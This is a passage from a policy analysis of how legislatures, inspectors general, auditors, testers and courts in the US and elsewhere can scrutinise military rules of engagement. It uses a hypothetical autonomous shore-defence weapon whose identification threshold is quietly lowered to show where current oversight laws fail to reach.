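- certify that the Pentagon has carried out another section of the US Code, which Defense News describes as concerning contractor support for clandestine and intelligence activities;
- hand over an unredacted investigation that the head of US Special Operations Command ordered on 20 January 2026;
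- hand over unredacted civilian harm investigations, with supporting documents, for three strikes in Yemen in April 2025 and one in Iran;
- submit an overdue report on allied support for Ukraine;
- provide unedited video of the boat strikes.

A strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Defense News reported that a US Tomahawk cruise missile killed at least 165 people there, most of them schoolgirls. According to The Washington Times, Pentagon officials have said they are investigating but have not confirmed that the United States was at fault. When asked about it in June, President Trump said he could have a report "for you tomorrow". By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

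Section 354 has a sensible check on the freeze: the Pentagon's comptroller would have to report every 30 days on how much travel money was available, committed and spent. Its conditions are less well designed. No money would be released until all seven were met, so the Pentagon has little reason to deliver one document early, although the rule also stops it from recovering the money with a token gesture. The bill does not name anyone to judge whether the Secretary "complies" with section 1067, so Pentagon lawyers would probably make that judgement first. The quarterly report, which the senators had complained about nine months earlier, is not among the conditions. Perhaps the Pentagon had started sending it, or the committee cared more about the orders.

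Representative Sam Liccardo of California proposed a similar freeze in the House. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Liccardo, 2026) would also set the cap at 25%, but the only conditions would be the Yemen and Minab investigations. The House Armed Services Committee had not included a travel cut in its own bill.

It is hard to know how much a minister minds losing travel money. Congress also withholds it over small matters. Section 355 of the same Senate bill would hold back 15% of the travel money for the office of the Secretary of the Air Force until the Secretary briefs Congress on the construction of a laboratory in Massachusetts. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found many reporting requirements and travel restrictions in the Senate version, and officials may come to treat such limits as routine. The 2025 limit seems to have produced at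 best part of what the committees wanted, since they asked for the orders and the video again the next year.

None of the 2026 provisions was law in early December. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's defence bill on 14 July because of the Iran war (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). Eight days later the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards a year-end package that would combine the defence act with a stopgap spending bill. He said negotiators might release a text that weekend (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026). Anyone relying on section 354 would need to check whether it is in that text. If the act does not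 pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, the bill dies and the committees have to start again.

### What presidents say they may withhold

Presidents of both parties have claimed a constitutional power to withhold some military information from Congress, even when a statute requires them to hand it over. They often make this claim in a signing statement, which explains how the administration will apply a bill the president has just signed. Signing statements do not change the law, but presidents use them to warn Congress which parts they might not follow.

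When Trump signed the fiscal 2026 defence act on 18 December 2025, the White House's *Statement by the President* listed 25 provisions that would require him to give Congress information such as national security secrets or internal deliberations. He said he would treat them consistently with his authority to withhold information whose disclosure could impair national security, foreign relations or the work of the executive branch. He singled out section 1622, which concerns sensitive programs and operations that "become compromised or fail". An autonomous weapon that attacked the wrong boat could well fit that description. He also objected to two sections that restrict funding until the administration has reorganised certain offices or notified Congress of certain decisions, so his objections extend to the kind of spending limit that Congress uses to enforce its requests.

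One provision on Trump's list, section 1245, amended the requirement for a report on allied support for Ukraine. Six months later, that report was among the documents the Senate committee wanted before it would release the travel money. The signing statement may not be why it was missing, but Congress had notice that the report might not come.

President Biden made a similar claim in softer terms in *Statement on Signing the James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act* (2022). He wrote that reports to Congress can include secret operational plans, and that the Constitution lets the President prevent their disclosure. But he also accepted that committees have legitimate needs. He relied on the "traditional accommodation practice", in which the two sides negotiate over what to share and how, and presumed that Congress had built this practice into its reporting requirements.

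Biden was firmer about section 6316 of that act, which required him to give certain committees all presidential orders and directives that direct or restrict the intelligence agencies. Like the execute-order laws, the section calls for the orders themselves instead of a report about them. He called it unconstitutional to the extent that it went beyond existing law on access to presidential communications, and said he would comply only if a committee's need outweighed the harm to confidentiality.

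Congress has a good case for seeing at least the execute orders. The Constitution makes the President commander in chief, but it gives Congress the power to raise armies and to make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". It also forbids the Treasury to pay out money without an appropriation. Congress can hardly regulate forces whose orders it may not read. Confidentiality helps advisers give a president frank advice, but that argument is weaker for an execute order, which is a final decision. Many officers already have the order, and under section 1067 the committees receive it up to 15 days after the military issues it.

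The remaining argument for refusal is that an order may describe an operation still under way, and a leak could get people killed. This is a much stronger reason to control how the committees read the order than to withhold it entirely. They can, for example, limit the number of staff who see it, as Wicker and Reed did when they named 11. But the Supreme Court has never settled whether Congress can compel a president to hand over military orders, so in practice the outcome depends on how much each side is willing to lose.

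### What an execute order leaves out

Suppose the Pentagon complied fully with both laws, and the naval base with the shore-defence system operated under an execute order. The committees would receive a document that probably named the mission, the forces, the area and the dates. It might authorise the base to use the system against hostile small boats. An order at this level would not usually contain a minimum identification score.

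Now suppose the commander lowers the minimum score for attack from 0.95 to 0.85, within the approved range. Nobody has to revise the execute order, so section 1067 does not apply. If a committee chair asks to review the order under section 1744, staff will read the same words as before. The quarterly summary will not change either. The Pentagon would have complied with both laws while the number of civilian boats wrongly eligible for attack rose from 2 a month to 20.

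| What Congress can ask for | When it should arrive | Would it show the change to 0.85? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quarterly report on execute orders | Every three months | No |
| Copy of a new or revised execute order | Within 15 days | Only if the order contains the score or incorporates the configuration |
| Review of an execute order | Within 30 days of a request | Only if the order contains the score or incorporates the configuration |
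| Unedited strike video | No deadline in either law | No, although it may show that the weapon hit the wrong boat |
| Full investigation of civilian harm | After the harm, often long after | Probably, if investigators kept the weapon's logs and configuration |

Based on the middle rows, a committee could request the execute order together with every document that it incorporates by reference, and name the configuration file explicitly. If the order incorporated a specific configuration, a new configuration would arguably revise the order, and the committees would be due a copy within 15 days. The Pentagon could answer that the file is a technical record and not part of the order, and the letter's summary of the two laws does not settle whether it is. Even if the copy arrived on time, about ten civilian boats would be wrongly eligible over those 15 days at 0.85, compared with one at 0.95.

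Clearances are another obstacle. The 11 staff who could read execute orders about drug cartels might not be cleared for a special access program that held an autonomous weapon's settings.

The Minab request shows why the last row of the table matters. The Washington Times reported that outside analysts suspect US target maps were out of date. If they are right, the rules of engagement may have been proper, and reading them would not have revealed the mistake, which would be in the loaded data. Similarly, an autonomous weapon could apply a 500-metre protected distance around every ferry terminal on its chart and still attack beside one that opened last year and is missing from the chart. An unredacted investigation report with its supporting documents could show such a mistake. It may be the most valuable document Congress can request for scrutinising encoded ROE, but it exists only because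 people have died.

### Parliaments in Britain, Germany and Australia

The British Parliament has no right to see rules of engagement. The government commits forces under the royal prerogative, a set of powers that ministers exercise on behalf of the Crown. It has usually let the House of Commons debate major deployments, but it has also acted before any debate, as with the air strikes on Yemen's Houthi movement in January 2024. Ministers can decline the Commons Defence Committee's requests for papers, and they generally refuse to discuss rules of engagement on the ground that doing so would help an adversary.

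Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has also been refused documents, although its members can read highly classified intelligence. It examined a 2015 drone strike in Syria that killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, and reported in 2017 that the government had not let it see the submissions officials had put to ministers before the strike. The committee had heard evidence about the decision, but without the papers it could not assure Parliament that it knew all the facts. An overseer who receives only a briefing on a weapon's settings would be in the same position.

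Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, is much stronger at the start of an operation. Since a Federal Constitutional Court ruling in 1994, the government has needed the Bundestag's approval for armed deployments abroad, and a 2005 law sets out the procedure. The government's request must state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, the capabilities of the force, the planned duration and the cost. The Bundestag can later withdraw its consent. But it cannot amend the request, and the request need not include the rules of engagement. A mandate for the shore-defence system might mention under "capabilities" that the force has an autonomous weapon, but it would not need to give the minimum score.

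More importantly, the Bundestag's defence committee can turn itself into a committee of inquiry, which can call witnesses and obtain files. It must do so if a quarter of its members demand it. It used this power after a German officer, Colonel Georg Klein, called in US aircraft on 4 September 2009 to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz in Afghanistan. The bombs killed about a hundred people, many of them civilians. To get air support, Klein had said that his troops were in contact with the enemy, but they were not.

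The written condition for air support was clear, but an officer had falsely reported that it was met, which no mandate or rulebook would have revealed. Members could establish what had happened because they could question the people involved and compare their accounts with the records. But the inquiry began only in December 2009, after the newspaper *Bild* had published details of secret material and a minister had resigned, and it reported in October 2011. The parties then disagreed about how to judge Klein's decision. A similar inquiry could find out who changed a weapon's score and why, but at that pace the weapon's software might have changed several times by then.

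Australia has instead created a permanent committee of legislators who can receive secrets. The new Parliamentary Joint Committee on Defence follows the design of the country's older committee on intelligence and security, which can hear classified evidence in private but may not require anyone to disclose "operationally sensitive information". A minimum score set on a weapon in use would very probably count as such information. A permanent committee can still learn over several years which questions to ask, and officials may volunteer more to people they know, but it then depends on their goodwill, whereas the Bundestag's inquiry could rely on a legal power.

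### When the secret belongs to an ally

A parliament with strong rights against its own government can still fail to get a document that another government owns, as the Dutch parliament did after an air strike on the Iraqi town of Hawija.

On the night of 2 June 2015, a Dutch F-16 in the US-led coalition against Islamic State bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside blew up with far more force than planners had expected, destroyed much of the surrounding district and killed at least 70 civilians. Later that month the defence minister told parliament that, as far as was known, Dutch forces had not caused civilian casualties. The Dutch public learned of the country's role only in October 2019, from the newspaper NRC and the broadcaster NOS.

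The government then appointed an independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister. It reported in January 2025, nearly ten years after the strike. As a safeguard, a Dutch officer in the coalition could veto any target assigned to Dutch aircraft, but the officer depended on intelligence and damage estimates that came largely from the United States. The commission concluded that the Dutch had relied too much on this information and had too little ability to check it. The commission couldn't check all of the information either, because it had no power to compel the Pentagon to open its files.

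Some of the failure was the Netherlands' own. A few weeks after the report came out, the Dutch defence ministry disclosed that it had found footage connected with the strike, which it had previously said no longer existed. An ally's secrecy can be both a real obstacle and a convenient explanation, so legislatures have reason to ask separately for whatever their own forces hold.

Governments normally share secrets on the condition that the recipient will not pass them on without the owner's consent. If the recipient breaks that condition, the ally may share less next time. The United States protects other countries' secrets on similar terms. Executive Order 13526 presumes that the unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information damages national security, so officials do not need to identify the damage in each case.

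Encoded ROE could make this dependence worse. Suppose a small ally buys the shore-defence system from an American company. The ally's officers choose the minimum score of 0.95 and the protected distance of 500 metres, and its parliament may be able to see both numbers. But the figure of 1 civilian boat in 10,000 comes from tests, and the test data may belong to the company or the US Navy. The parliament would then know the settings but not how many civilian boats they put at risk. Like the Dutch officer in the coalition, the ally's commander could veto a target but would depend on someone else's evidence about what the target was.

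As with trade secrets, the ally should settle this before it signs the contract or joins the coalition. It can take part only on condition that it gets access to the test data and permission to show them to a few cleared legislators. A parliament that votes on deployments can insist on this. The Bundestag could not write such a condition into a mandate itself, but it could say beforehand that it would reject a mandate that lacked one.

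## What inspectors general, auditors and testers can reach

A congressional committee mostly has to wait for the Pentagon to send it documents, but the Pentagon's inspector general can send staff to the naval base to ask the operators what they do in their 10 seconds and read the settings off the weapon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, and the Pentagon's operational test office can also get closer to a setting than most legislators can, though none of the three offices can change it.

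### What the inspector general may see

An inspector general looks for waste, fraud and abuse inside a government body, and reports to its head and to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 of them. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own inspectors general, under different laws. The Air Force's inspector general uncovered General Lavelle's missions in 1972.

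On paper, the Pentagon office has very broad access. The Department of Defense's *DoD Office of Inspector General Access to Records and Information* (2024) requires that the inspector general's staff have timely access to all records on the department's programmes, whatever their classification or format, and lets them take copies once someone has confirmed their clearances. This would include the shore-defence weapon's configuration file and any legal advice the department holds about it. For a special access program, they must also send a request form to the office that manages such programs. Apart from a few limits elsewhere in the law, only the Secretary of Defense can refuse them access.

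This access lets inspectors compare records that a committee would probably never see together. They could check the settings senior officials approved against the fielded configuration and the change log. If the minimum score was 0.95 at approval and is 0.85 now, they could ask the commander why it was lowered, and ask the operators whether they have been cancelling more attacks since the change.

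The comparison works only if somebody kept the records. If the base keeps no log of changes, an inspector may see only the current value. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon had scrapped a records database and cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians.

The inspector general can also compel a contractor's engineers to testify, which would help if a company wrote the software that computes the score. The office must tell the Attorney General seven days before it issues a subpoena, and it can't use one to make federal employees testify.

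### How a defence secretary can stop an inquiry

The main exception to this access is section 408 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. It lets the Secretary of Defense stop an inquiry, block access to information or prevent a subpoena, after determining that this is necessary to preserve US national security interests. This power applies when the inquiry needs information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security.

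A weapon's settings could easily fall under this exception. Officials could call the fielded configuration part of an operational plan or, if that seemed hard to justify, invoke the catch-all at the end of the list.

Suppose inspectors ask for the configuration file and the combatant command in charge of the base objects. Between them, the statute and the Pentagon's instruction set out these steps:

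1. The command has 15 working days to send its objection to the inspector general in writing.
2. The inspector general has another 15 working days to pass the objection to the Secretary.
3. The Secretary decides, with no deadline in either text.
4. If the Secretary uses the power, the inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days.
5. The Secretary must give Congress the reasons within 30 days after that.

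Step 3 has no deadline, which is a serious gap. A Secretary who never answers has arguably not used the power, so there is nothing to report under section 408, but the inspectors still don't have the file. The inspector general could still tell Congress, because the office has a general duty to keep Congress informed of serious problems. Even when everyone meets the deadlines, Congress may wait 60 days after a refusal to learn the reasons. In those 60 days, about 40 civilian boats would be wrongly eligible for attack at a score of 0.85.

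Several other agency heads have similar powers and have rarely used them. GAO asked the inspector general's office at each of seven agencies, including the Pentagon, whether the agency's head had ever used the power, and *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) reports one case. In January 1998 the Attorney General delayed a report on allegations about the CIA, the Nicaraguan Contras and crack cocaine because it contained information about an ongoing drug investigation. The inspector general published it unchanged six months later. There seems to be no public report of a defence secretary using the power since 2009.

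That record is mildly reassuring. But inspectors who expect a refusal may choose a safer subject, and no statistic would show it.

### The dismissals of January 2025

A president who wants to stop an inquiry can also dismiss the inspector general. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' written notice with a "substantive rationale", a requirement Congress tightened in 2022.

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general with immediate effect, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch, who had approved the instruction on access to records ten weeks earlier. Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found that the dismissals had broken the law, which requires 30 days' notice to Congress. She declined to reinstate the plaintiffs because the President could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The notice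 rule therefore gives Congress a month's warning at most, and a president who ignores it may face few consequences.

The post is no longer vacant. Platte Moring signed the office's first report on the Iran war as inspector general. The wider system looks weaker, though. The Congressional Research Service notes that staff and budget cuts appear to have affected at least some inspectors general, and cites an early analysis that found some offices produced far fewer reports in the first half of fiscal 2026. Some offices reportedly now have political appointees in management.

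The Pentagon's inspector general has still investigated the department's own Secretary, concluding in December 2025 that Hegseth had sent sensitive, nonpublic operational information over the messaging app Signal on his personal phone (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025). The report also describes him as the department's head classification authority, with the power to decide what needs protection. The Secretary can therefore declassify a weapon's setting for his own purposes and, under section 408, keep the inspector general from seeing it.

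Hegseth announced new rules for inspectors general on 30 September 2025, while that investigation was under way, as an opinion piece in Common Dreams pointed out. He told senior officers that day that there would be no more anonymous complaints. The law still bans reprisals and forbids the Pentagon's inspector general from revealing a complainant's identity without consent, unless disclosure is unavoidable. But a technician who noticed the change to 0.85 might still not want to sign a complaint about it.

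### What the office has examined

The DoD Office of Inspector General's most relevant recent inquiry concerns the boat strikes. The office told the Pentagon in a memo of 11 May, *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026), that it would check whether targeting operations in Latin America had followed the military's standard six-phase procedure. The phases run from the commander's intent, through target development, analysis, decision and execution, to a final assessment. Staff would work at the Pentagon and at Southern Command's headquarters in Florida.

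The office started this evaluation on its own initiative, without a request from Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Watchdog Will Probe US Attacks on Boats in the Caribbean* (2026). It gave no completion date. PBS's *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military’s boat strikes in Latin America* reported that the office will not examine whether the strikes were legal, although most of the argument is about their legality.

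Checking procedure is worthwhile, because a skipped phase could explain a wrong target. But an evaluation could find that officers completed all six phases and still not settle whether they should have attacked anyone. Encoded ROE would make this problem worse. An inspector who asked only whether the commander had stayed within the approved range would report full compliance at 0.85, however great the danger to civilian boats. Readers of such a report should check its stated objective first. The May memo at least allows the office to revise its objective during the evaluation.

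Changes to the target lists may most need checking. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who said the administration had broadened target categories and lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force. In a weapon's software, broader target categories would be a wider permitted target class.

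The office also leads oversight of the Iran war, together with the inspectors general for the State Department and the US Agency for International Development. *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war* (Brest, 2026) described this as a comprehensive review, but so far it has mostly covered costs and losses. The first quarterly report, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), covers the war up to 30 June and reports a cost of $33.4 billion and 417 wounded service members. Its chapters cover the mission and its resources, US losses, and diplomatic and economic activity, and none is about targeting or civilian harm.

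The Pentagon has run its investigation of the Minab school strike separately. Lawmakers were demanding its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

Even a thorough evaluation of targeting might stay secret. The law generally requires inspectors general to post their evaluations online within three days of giving the agency head the final version, but the public may see only the title of a classified one. In November 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General listed an evaluation of how the military tracks objects in space, with a note that no redacted version was available. This is a shallow secret, meaning that the public knows the report exists, so anyone can at least request it.

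A short summary can also omit the evidence readers need to check it. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and interviewed participants. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law. The Pentagon kept his report classified and released a one-page summary, so the public learned what kind of mistakes he had found but not the evidence for his legal conclusion.

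### What an inspector general cannot do

An inspector general can recommend that the commander restore the score to 0.95, but can't order it. Inspectors general report to Congress every six months on recommendations that agencies haven't carried out, so a weapon could stay on the wrong setting for months before Congress receives the report.

The inspector general has a faster route for "particularly serious or flagrant" problems. The office reports them to the Secretary, who must pass the report to Congress unaltered within seven days. This is probably the office's best tool against a dangerous setting, because at 0.85 only about five civilian boats would become wrongly eligible in that week. It works only if the inspector general recognises a change of 0.10 as a serious problem.

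Inspectors general can hire their own staff, but an office staffed mainly by auditors, investigators and lawyers may have few people with the technical skill to tell what a score does or judge whether the tests behind it were realistic.

### The Government Accountability Office

The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, is much harder to remove. The appointment is for a single 15-year term, and Congress can end it early only by impeachment or a joint resolution. GAO works for Congress, so a committee can ask it to send cleared auditors to look into a weapon.

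GAO has a legal right to the records of federal agencies. If an agency refuses, the Comptroller General can send its head a written request. The agency head has 20 days to reply, after which the Comptroller General can report the refusal to the President and Congress. After another 20 days, GAO can sue. The President can block a suit over activities he designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and the White House can block one over certain deliberative or law enforcement records. Classification alone cannot block a suit, so GAO's position is stronger than an inspector general's under section 408.

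GAO rarely goes to court. It sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for records of his energy task force, and a judge dismissed the case because the Comptroller General lacked standing. Congress confirmed by law in 2017 that GAO can sue for records, but a case over a weapon's settings could still take years. GAO usually relies on cooperation, and on the Pentagon's wish to stay on reasonable terms with the committees that fund it.

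GAO's recommendations are not binding either. In March 2024 it recommended improvements to the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm. The Trump administration ended that programme in 2025, as Allam reported.

### The office that tests the weapons

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials in which ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. By law the Director can see any Pentagon records needed for the job and reports to Congress every year. A major weapon can't go into full production until this testing is complete. This office may be the most useful of the three for scrutinising encoded ROE, because its tests could measure the error rate at each score.

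The testing office's influence is greatest before full production. Years later, a commander could lower the score from 0.95 to another value within the approved range, and the published results would still describe the weapon at 0.95. Readers of a test report therefore need to know which settings the testers used and whether they tried the whole approved range. The public may not be able to find out, because the office has kept some findings out of its public annual reports in recent years.

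The office has also become much smaller. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said the office had redundant functions and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

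The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act would add to the office's duties by having it ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The two plans don't fit together well, because measuring an error rate of 1 in 10,000 takes a great deal of traffic, and testers have to repeat the measurement when the software changes.

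Other parts of the draft would help every overseer. The weapons would have to record their target selection data and logic, and the Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could show, for example, that operators had cancelled 15 attacks on fishing boats in a month, before anyone was hurt. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

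### Germany's commissioner for the armed forces

In Germany, the defence minister cannot dismiss the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces. The Bundestag elects the commissioner by secret ballot for a five-year term, and only the Bundestag can vote to remove the commissioner early. Any soldier can write to the commissioner without going through a superior. The commissioner can visit any unit at any time without warning, and can demand files and information from the ministry and everyone under it.

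The minister can still refuse on compelling grounds of secrecy. But the minister or the permanent deputy must make that decision personally, and the minister must defend it before the Bundestag's defence committee. This resembles section 408, except that a German minister who refuses must answer to the body that chose the commissioner. A US defence secretary can instead send a written statement up to 60 days later, and the president he serves can dismiss the inspector general.

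The commissioner would not necessarily be good at examining encoded ROE. The job is mainly to protect soldiers' rights and the principles of leadership in the armed forces, so the commissioner might never examine a minimum score unless a soldier complained about it or the defence committee ordered an inquiry. The commissioner also has a small staff and, like the American offices, no power to change the setting.

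## When a court will look at the rules

A court can order a government to change a rule, which inspectors general, auditors and Germany's commissioner cannot do. Rules of engagement come before a judge in four main ways. Someone may challenge the rules themselves, sue for a copy, need them as evidence in a criminal trial, or bring a claim after a death. Judges probably have the best chance of reading secret rules in a criminal trial, because a government that refuses to hand them over can lose its case. In most of the other cases, a refusal puts the person suing at a disadvantage.

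### A challenge to the rules: Yesh Din

On 30 March 2018 tens of thousands of Palestinians began a series of protests along the fence between Gaza and Israel. The Israeli government described them as violent riots that Hamas had organised as cover for attacks, while Israeli human rights groups described civilian protests with some violence. Soldiers killed at least 120 Palestinians at the border in less than two months, according to Yesh Din, one of those groups. The Government of Israel's *The Violent Riots and Attacks in the Border Area* notes that a Hamas leader said 50 of those killed on 14 May, the deadliest day, were Hamas members.

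Yesh Din and three other groups petitioned Israel's Supreme Court on 15 April, and Adalah and Al Mezan followed on 23 April. None of them had read the rules of engagement, but to the best of their knowledge, the rules let soldiers shoot "central inciters" and "central rioters" who were not putting anyone's life in danger. The first four groups asked the court to revoke any such order. Adalah and Al Mezan asked it to ban the use of snipers and live ammunition to disperse crowds.

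At a hearing on 30 April, the state offered to show the secret rules to the three judges alone, together with explanations and classified intelligence about the protests. *The Supreme Court of Israel Dismisses a Petition Against Gaza Rules of Engagement* (Chachko and Shany, 2018) explains that the court's procedures require the petitioners' consent for this. The petitioners agreed to let the judges read the rules, but only if the state gave them no other material in private. The judges rejected that condition and warned that a refusal could lead the court to presume that the state had acted lawfully. The petitioners still refused, so the judges never saw the rules.

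The judges relied instead on the state's public description of the rules, which said that soldiers had to use warnings and non-lethal means first. If a riot still posed an actual and imminent danger to soldiers or civilians, soldiers could, as a last resort, fire precisely at the legs of a central rioter or inciter. The Attorney General and the army's chief lawyer had approved the wording.

On 24 May the court unanimously dismissed both petitions. In the main opinion, Melcer (2018), in *Yesh Din v. IDF Chief of Staff*, gave two reasons: judges should show great restraint about military operations, especially ongoing ones, and the court knew too little about whom soldiers had shot and why. The court's president, Esther Hayut, agreed and relied on the presumption of lawfulness, but cautiously wrote that the references the state had supplied did not ground the category of "central rioter or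 central inciter" in international law. She dismissed the case without reading how the army defined that category, which in a weapon's software would be a permitted target class.

The public description was also hard to reconcile with the injuries. Adalah's *Israeli Supreme Court gives green light to continued use of live fire* (2018) reports that 94% of the people killed had been hit in the upper body and that the court refused to watch videos of the shootings. Melcer mentioned the allegation about upper-body wounds and left the army to investigate it.

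### Whether the petitioners should have refused

The petitioners had good reasons to refuse a closed session. Nobody there would have challenged the state's intelligence, which might have persuaded the judges that the crowds were more dangerous than they looked. Their main argument was that the law forbids soldiers to shoot people who are not endangering life, and a judge can compare the wording of a rule with that principle without knowing anything about Hamas. If they had lost there, they might never have learned why, and the state could have announced that the Supreme Court had read its rules and found nothing wrong.

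But their refusal meant that no judge compared the public description with the secret text. The text might have contained an exception that the description left out, and Hayut was already sceptical about one of its categories. Melcer's argument about the condition was also reasonable. He wrote that the rules treated different situations differently, so nobody could interpret them without understanding those situations. This is even more true of encoded ROE, because a judge who read "0.85" with no explanation would learn almost nothing.

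On balance the refusal looks like a mistake, though it may not have changed the result. The court defers to the army so heavily on operations that it might have dismissed the petitions anyway, but it would at least have had to do so knowing what the rules contained.

A better arrangement would have let someone argue the petitioners' side in private. A 2013 British law lets a civil court hear secret evidence while a "special advocate", a lawyer with a security clearance, represents the excluded party. The advocate normally cannot discuss the case with that party after seeing the secret material. In a case about the shore-defence system, the advocate could ask the navy for the error rate at 0.85, but could not then ask a fishing crew whether the navy had tested with the right kinds of boat.

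The judges in *Yesh Din* also separated the legality of the rules, which courts review, from how soldiers applied them, which the army investigates first. Just Security's *Analysis of Israel's Supreme Court Decision Allowing Lethal Force in Gaza* (2018) objects that senior officers had approved the shots under the rules, so disobedient soldiers were not the main issue. The petitioners were disputing the state's premise that any breach of the fence posed an imminent threat to life. Chachko and Shany add that the Israeli army's past investigations were better at checking whether soldiers had followed orders than whether the orders were lawful.

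An autonomous weapon makes this separation harder to defend. Army investigators who looked only for breaches would find none, and the court would have left those same investigators to examine the score itself, the one thing worth examining.

### Why American judges seldom get that far

A federal court in the United States would probably dismiss a similar challenge before anyone offered to show the judge anything. Under the political question doctrine, federal judges decline to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the President, or for which there is no legal standard a court could apply.

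In 1998 President Clinton ordered a missile strike on a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that he believed was connected to Osama bin Laden. The owners denied the connection and sued for compensation and defamation. A panel of appeal judges in Washington dismissed the case as a political question (Griffith, 2009). The full court reheard it and reached the same result (Griffith, 2010). To decide whether the strike was justified, the judges would have had to second-guess the President's assessment of a military threat.

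Four of the nine judges agreed only with the result. One of them, Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, argued that the doctrine should not block a claim that the government broke a statute. If courts adopted that view, Congress could make settings easier to challenge by putting limits on them in a statute, such as a ban on firing without a link to an operator.

Anyone who sues also needs "standing", meaning a concrete injury of their own. In 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi asked a court to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, an American citizen in Yemen, unless Anwar posed an imminent threat to life. He also asked for the secret criteria officials used in deciding to kill a citizen. Judge John Bates dismissed the case, *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, that December, ruling that the father had no standing to bring his son's claim and that the decision to target Anwar was a political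 question. A US drone killed Anwar nine months later. The family sued for damages, and in 2014 another judge held that the court could hear the case but dismissed it because the law gave the family no remedy against the officials responsible.

A fishing crew near the naval base would have an even harder time. They would have to show that the weapon was likely to injure them, and the best evidence would be the score and the error rate, which are secret.

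### Suing for a copy

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a government record and sue if an agency withholds it. Exemption 1 lets an agency withhold records that officials have properly classified under an executive order. The judge may read the record in private before deciding, but does not have to.

Nick Turse, the journalist who reported on the Pentagon's cuts to civilian protection, asked in March 2019 for the military's review of a drone strike in Somalia that had killed a woman and her four-year-old daughter on 1 April 2018. The military released parts of a 117-page investigation and of a six-page exhibit that included rules of engagement. Turse sued for more. He argued that officials had classified the rest to hide mistakes or violations of law, which Executive Order 13526 forbids. He pointed to news reports that a second strike had killed the mother and child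 as they ran from a truck, and that the drone's operators were inexperienced and under time pressure.

In February 2025, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the Pentagon in *Turse v. U.S. Department of Defense*. A court asks only whether the agency has "plausibly asserted" that it classified the material properly, and it presumes that the agency's sworn statements are in good faith. Turse needed evidence of bad faith to overcome that presumption, and news articles were not enough. Mehta treated the military's release of some damaging facts as a sign of its good faith, and he declined to read the withheld passages himself.

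An outsider probably could not meet this standard, because the best evidence that officials hid a mistake would often be in the classified passages. The ban on classifying information to conceal wrongdoing is therefore much more useful to someone with a clearance than to an outsider who sues.

Exemption 1 does not defeat every request, since lawsuits have led to the release of parts of the government's drone-strike policies. Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. A request for the shore-defence weapon's minimum score would almost certainly fail, but one for the rule that the weapon holds fire when it has no link has a better chance, if officials have left that rule unclassified.

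In 2011 the Supreme Court narrowed another exemption, which agencies had used to withhold unclassified internal manuals. From the middle of that decade the Pentagon tried to close this gap by repeatedly asking Congress for a new exemption covering unclassified tactics, techniques, procedures and rules of engagement if their release could give an enemy an operational advantage. Congress repeatedly left it out of the annual defence act.

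The proposal has a sensible purpose, since troops need manuals they can carry and share with allies, and an enemy could learn from even an unclassified manual. But the new exemption would have let officials withhold an unclassified rule without taking the steps the classification order requires, such as setting a date or event for its release.

### When the government wants a conviction

Soldiers on trial for an unlawful killing often argue that they followed their rules of engagement, so the court needs to know what the rules were. In 2013 a US court-martial convicted First Lieutenant Clint Lorance of murder after he ordered his soldiers to fire at three Afghan men on a motorcycle, two of whom died. Soldiers testified that Lorance had told them the rules now let them shoot motorcycles on sight, which was false. President Trump pardoned him in 2019.

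Military Rule of Evidence 505 governs secrets in such trials. An accused who wants to use classified information must tell the prosecution and the judge beforehand. The judge can examine it in a closed hearing and decide whether the defence needs it. The government may offer a substitute, such as an unclassified summary or an admission of the relevant facts. If the judge finds the substitute inadequate and the government still refuses to release the original, the judge can strike out testimony or dismiss the charges. The court can also close the parts of the trial that deal with secrets, so the judge, jury and defence lawyers may see rules that the public can't.

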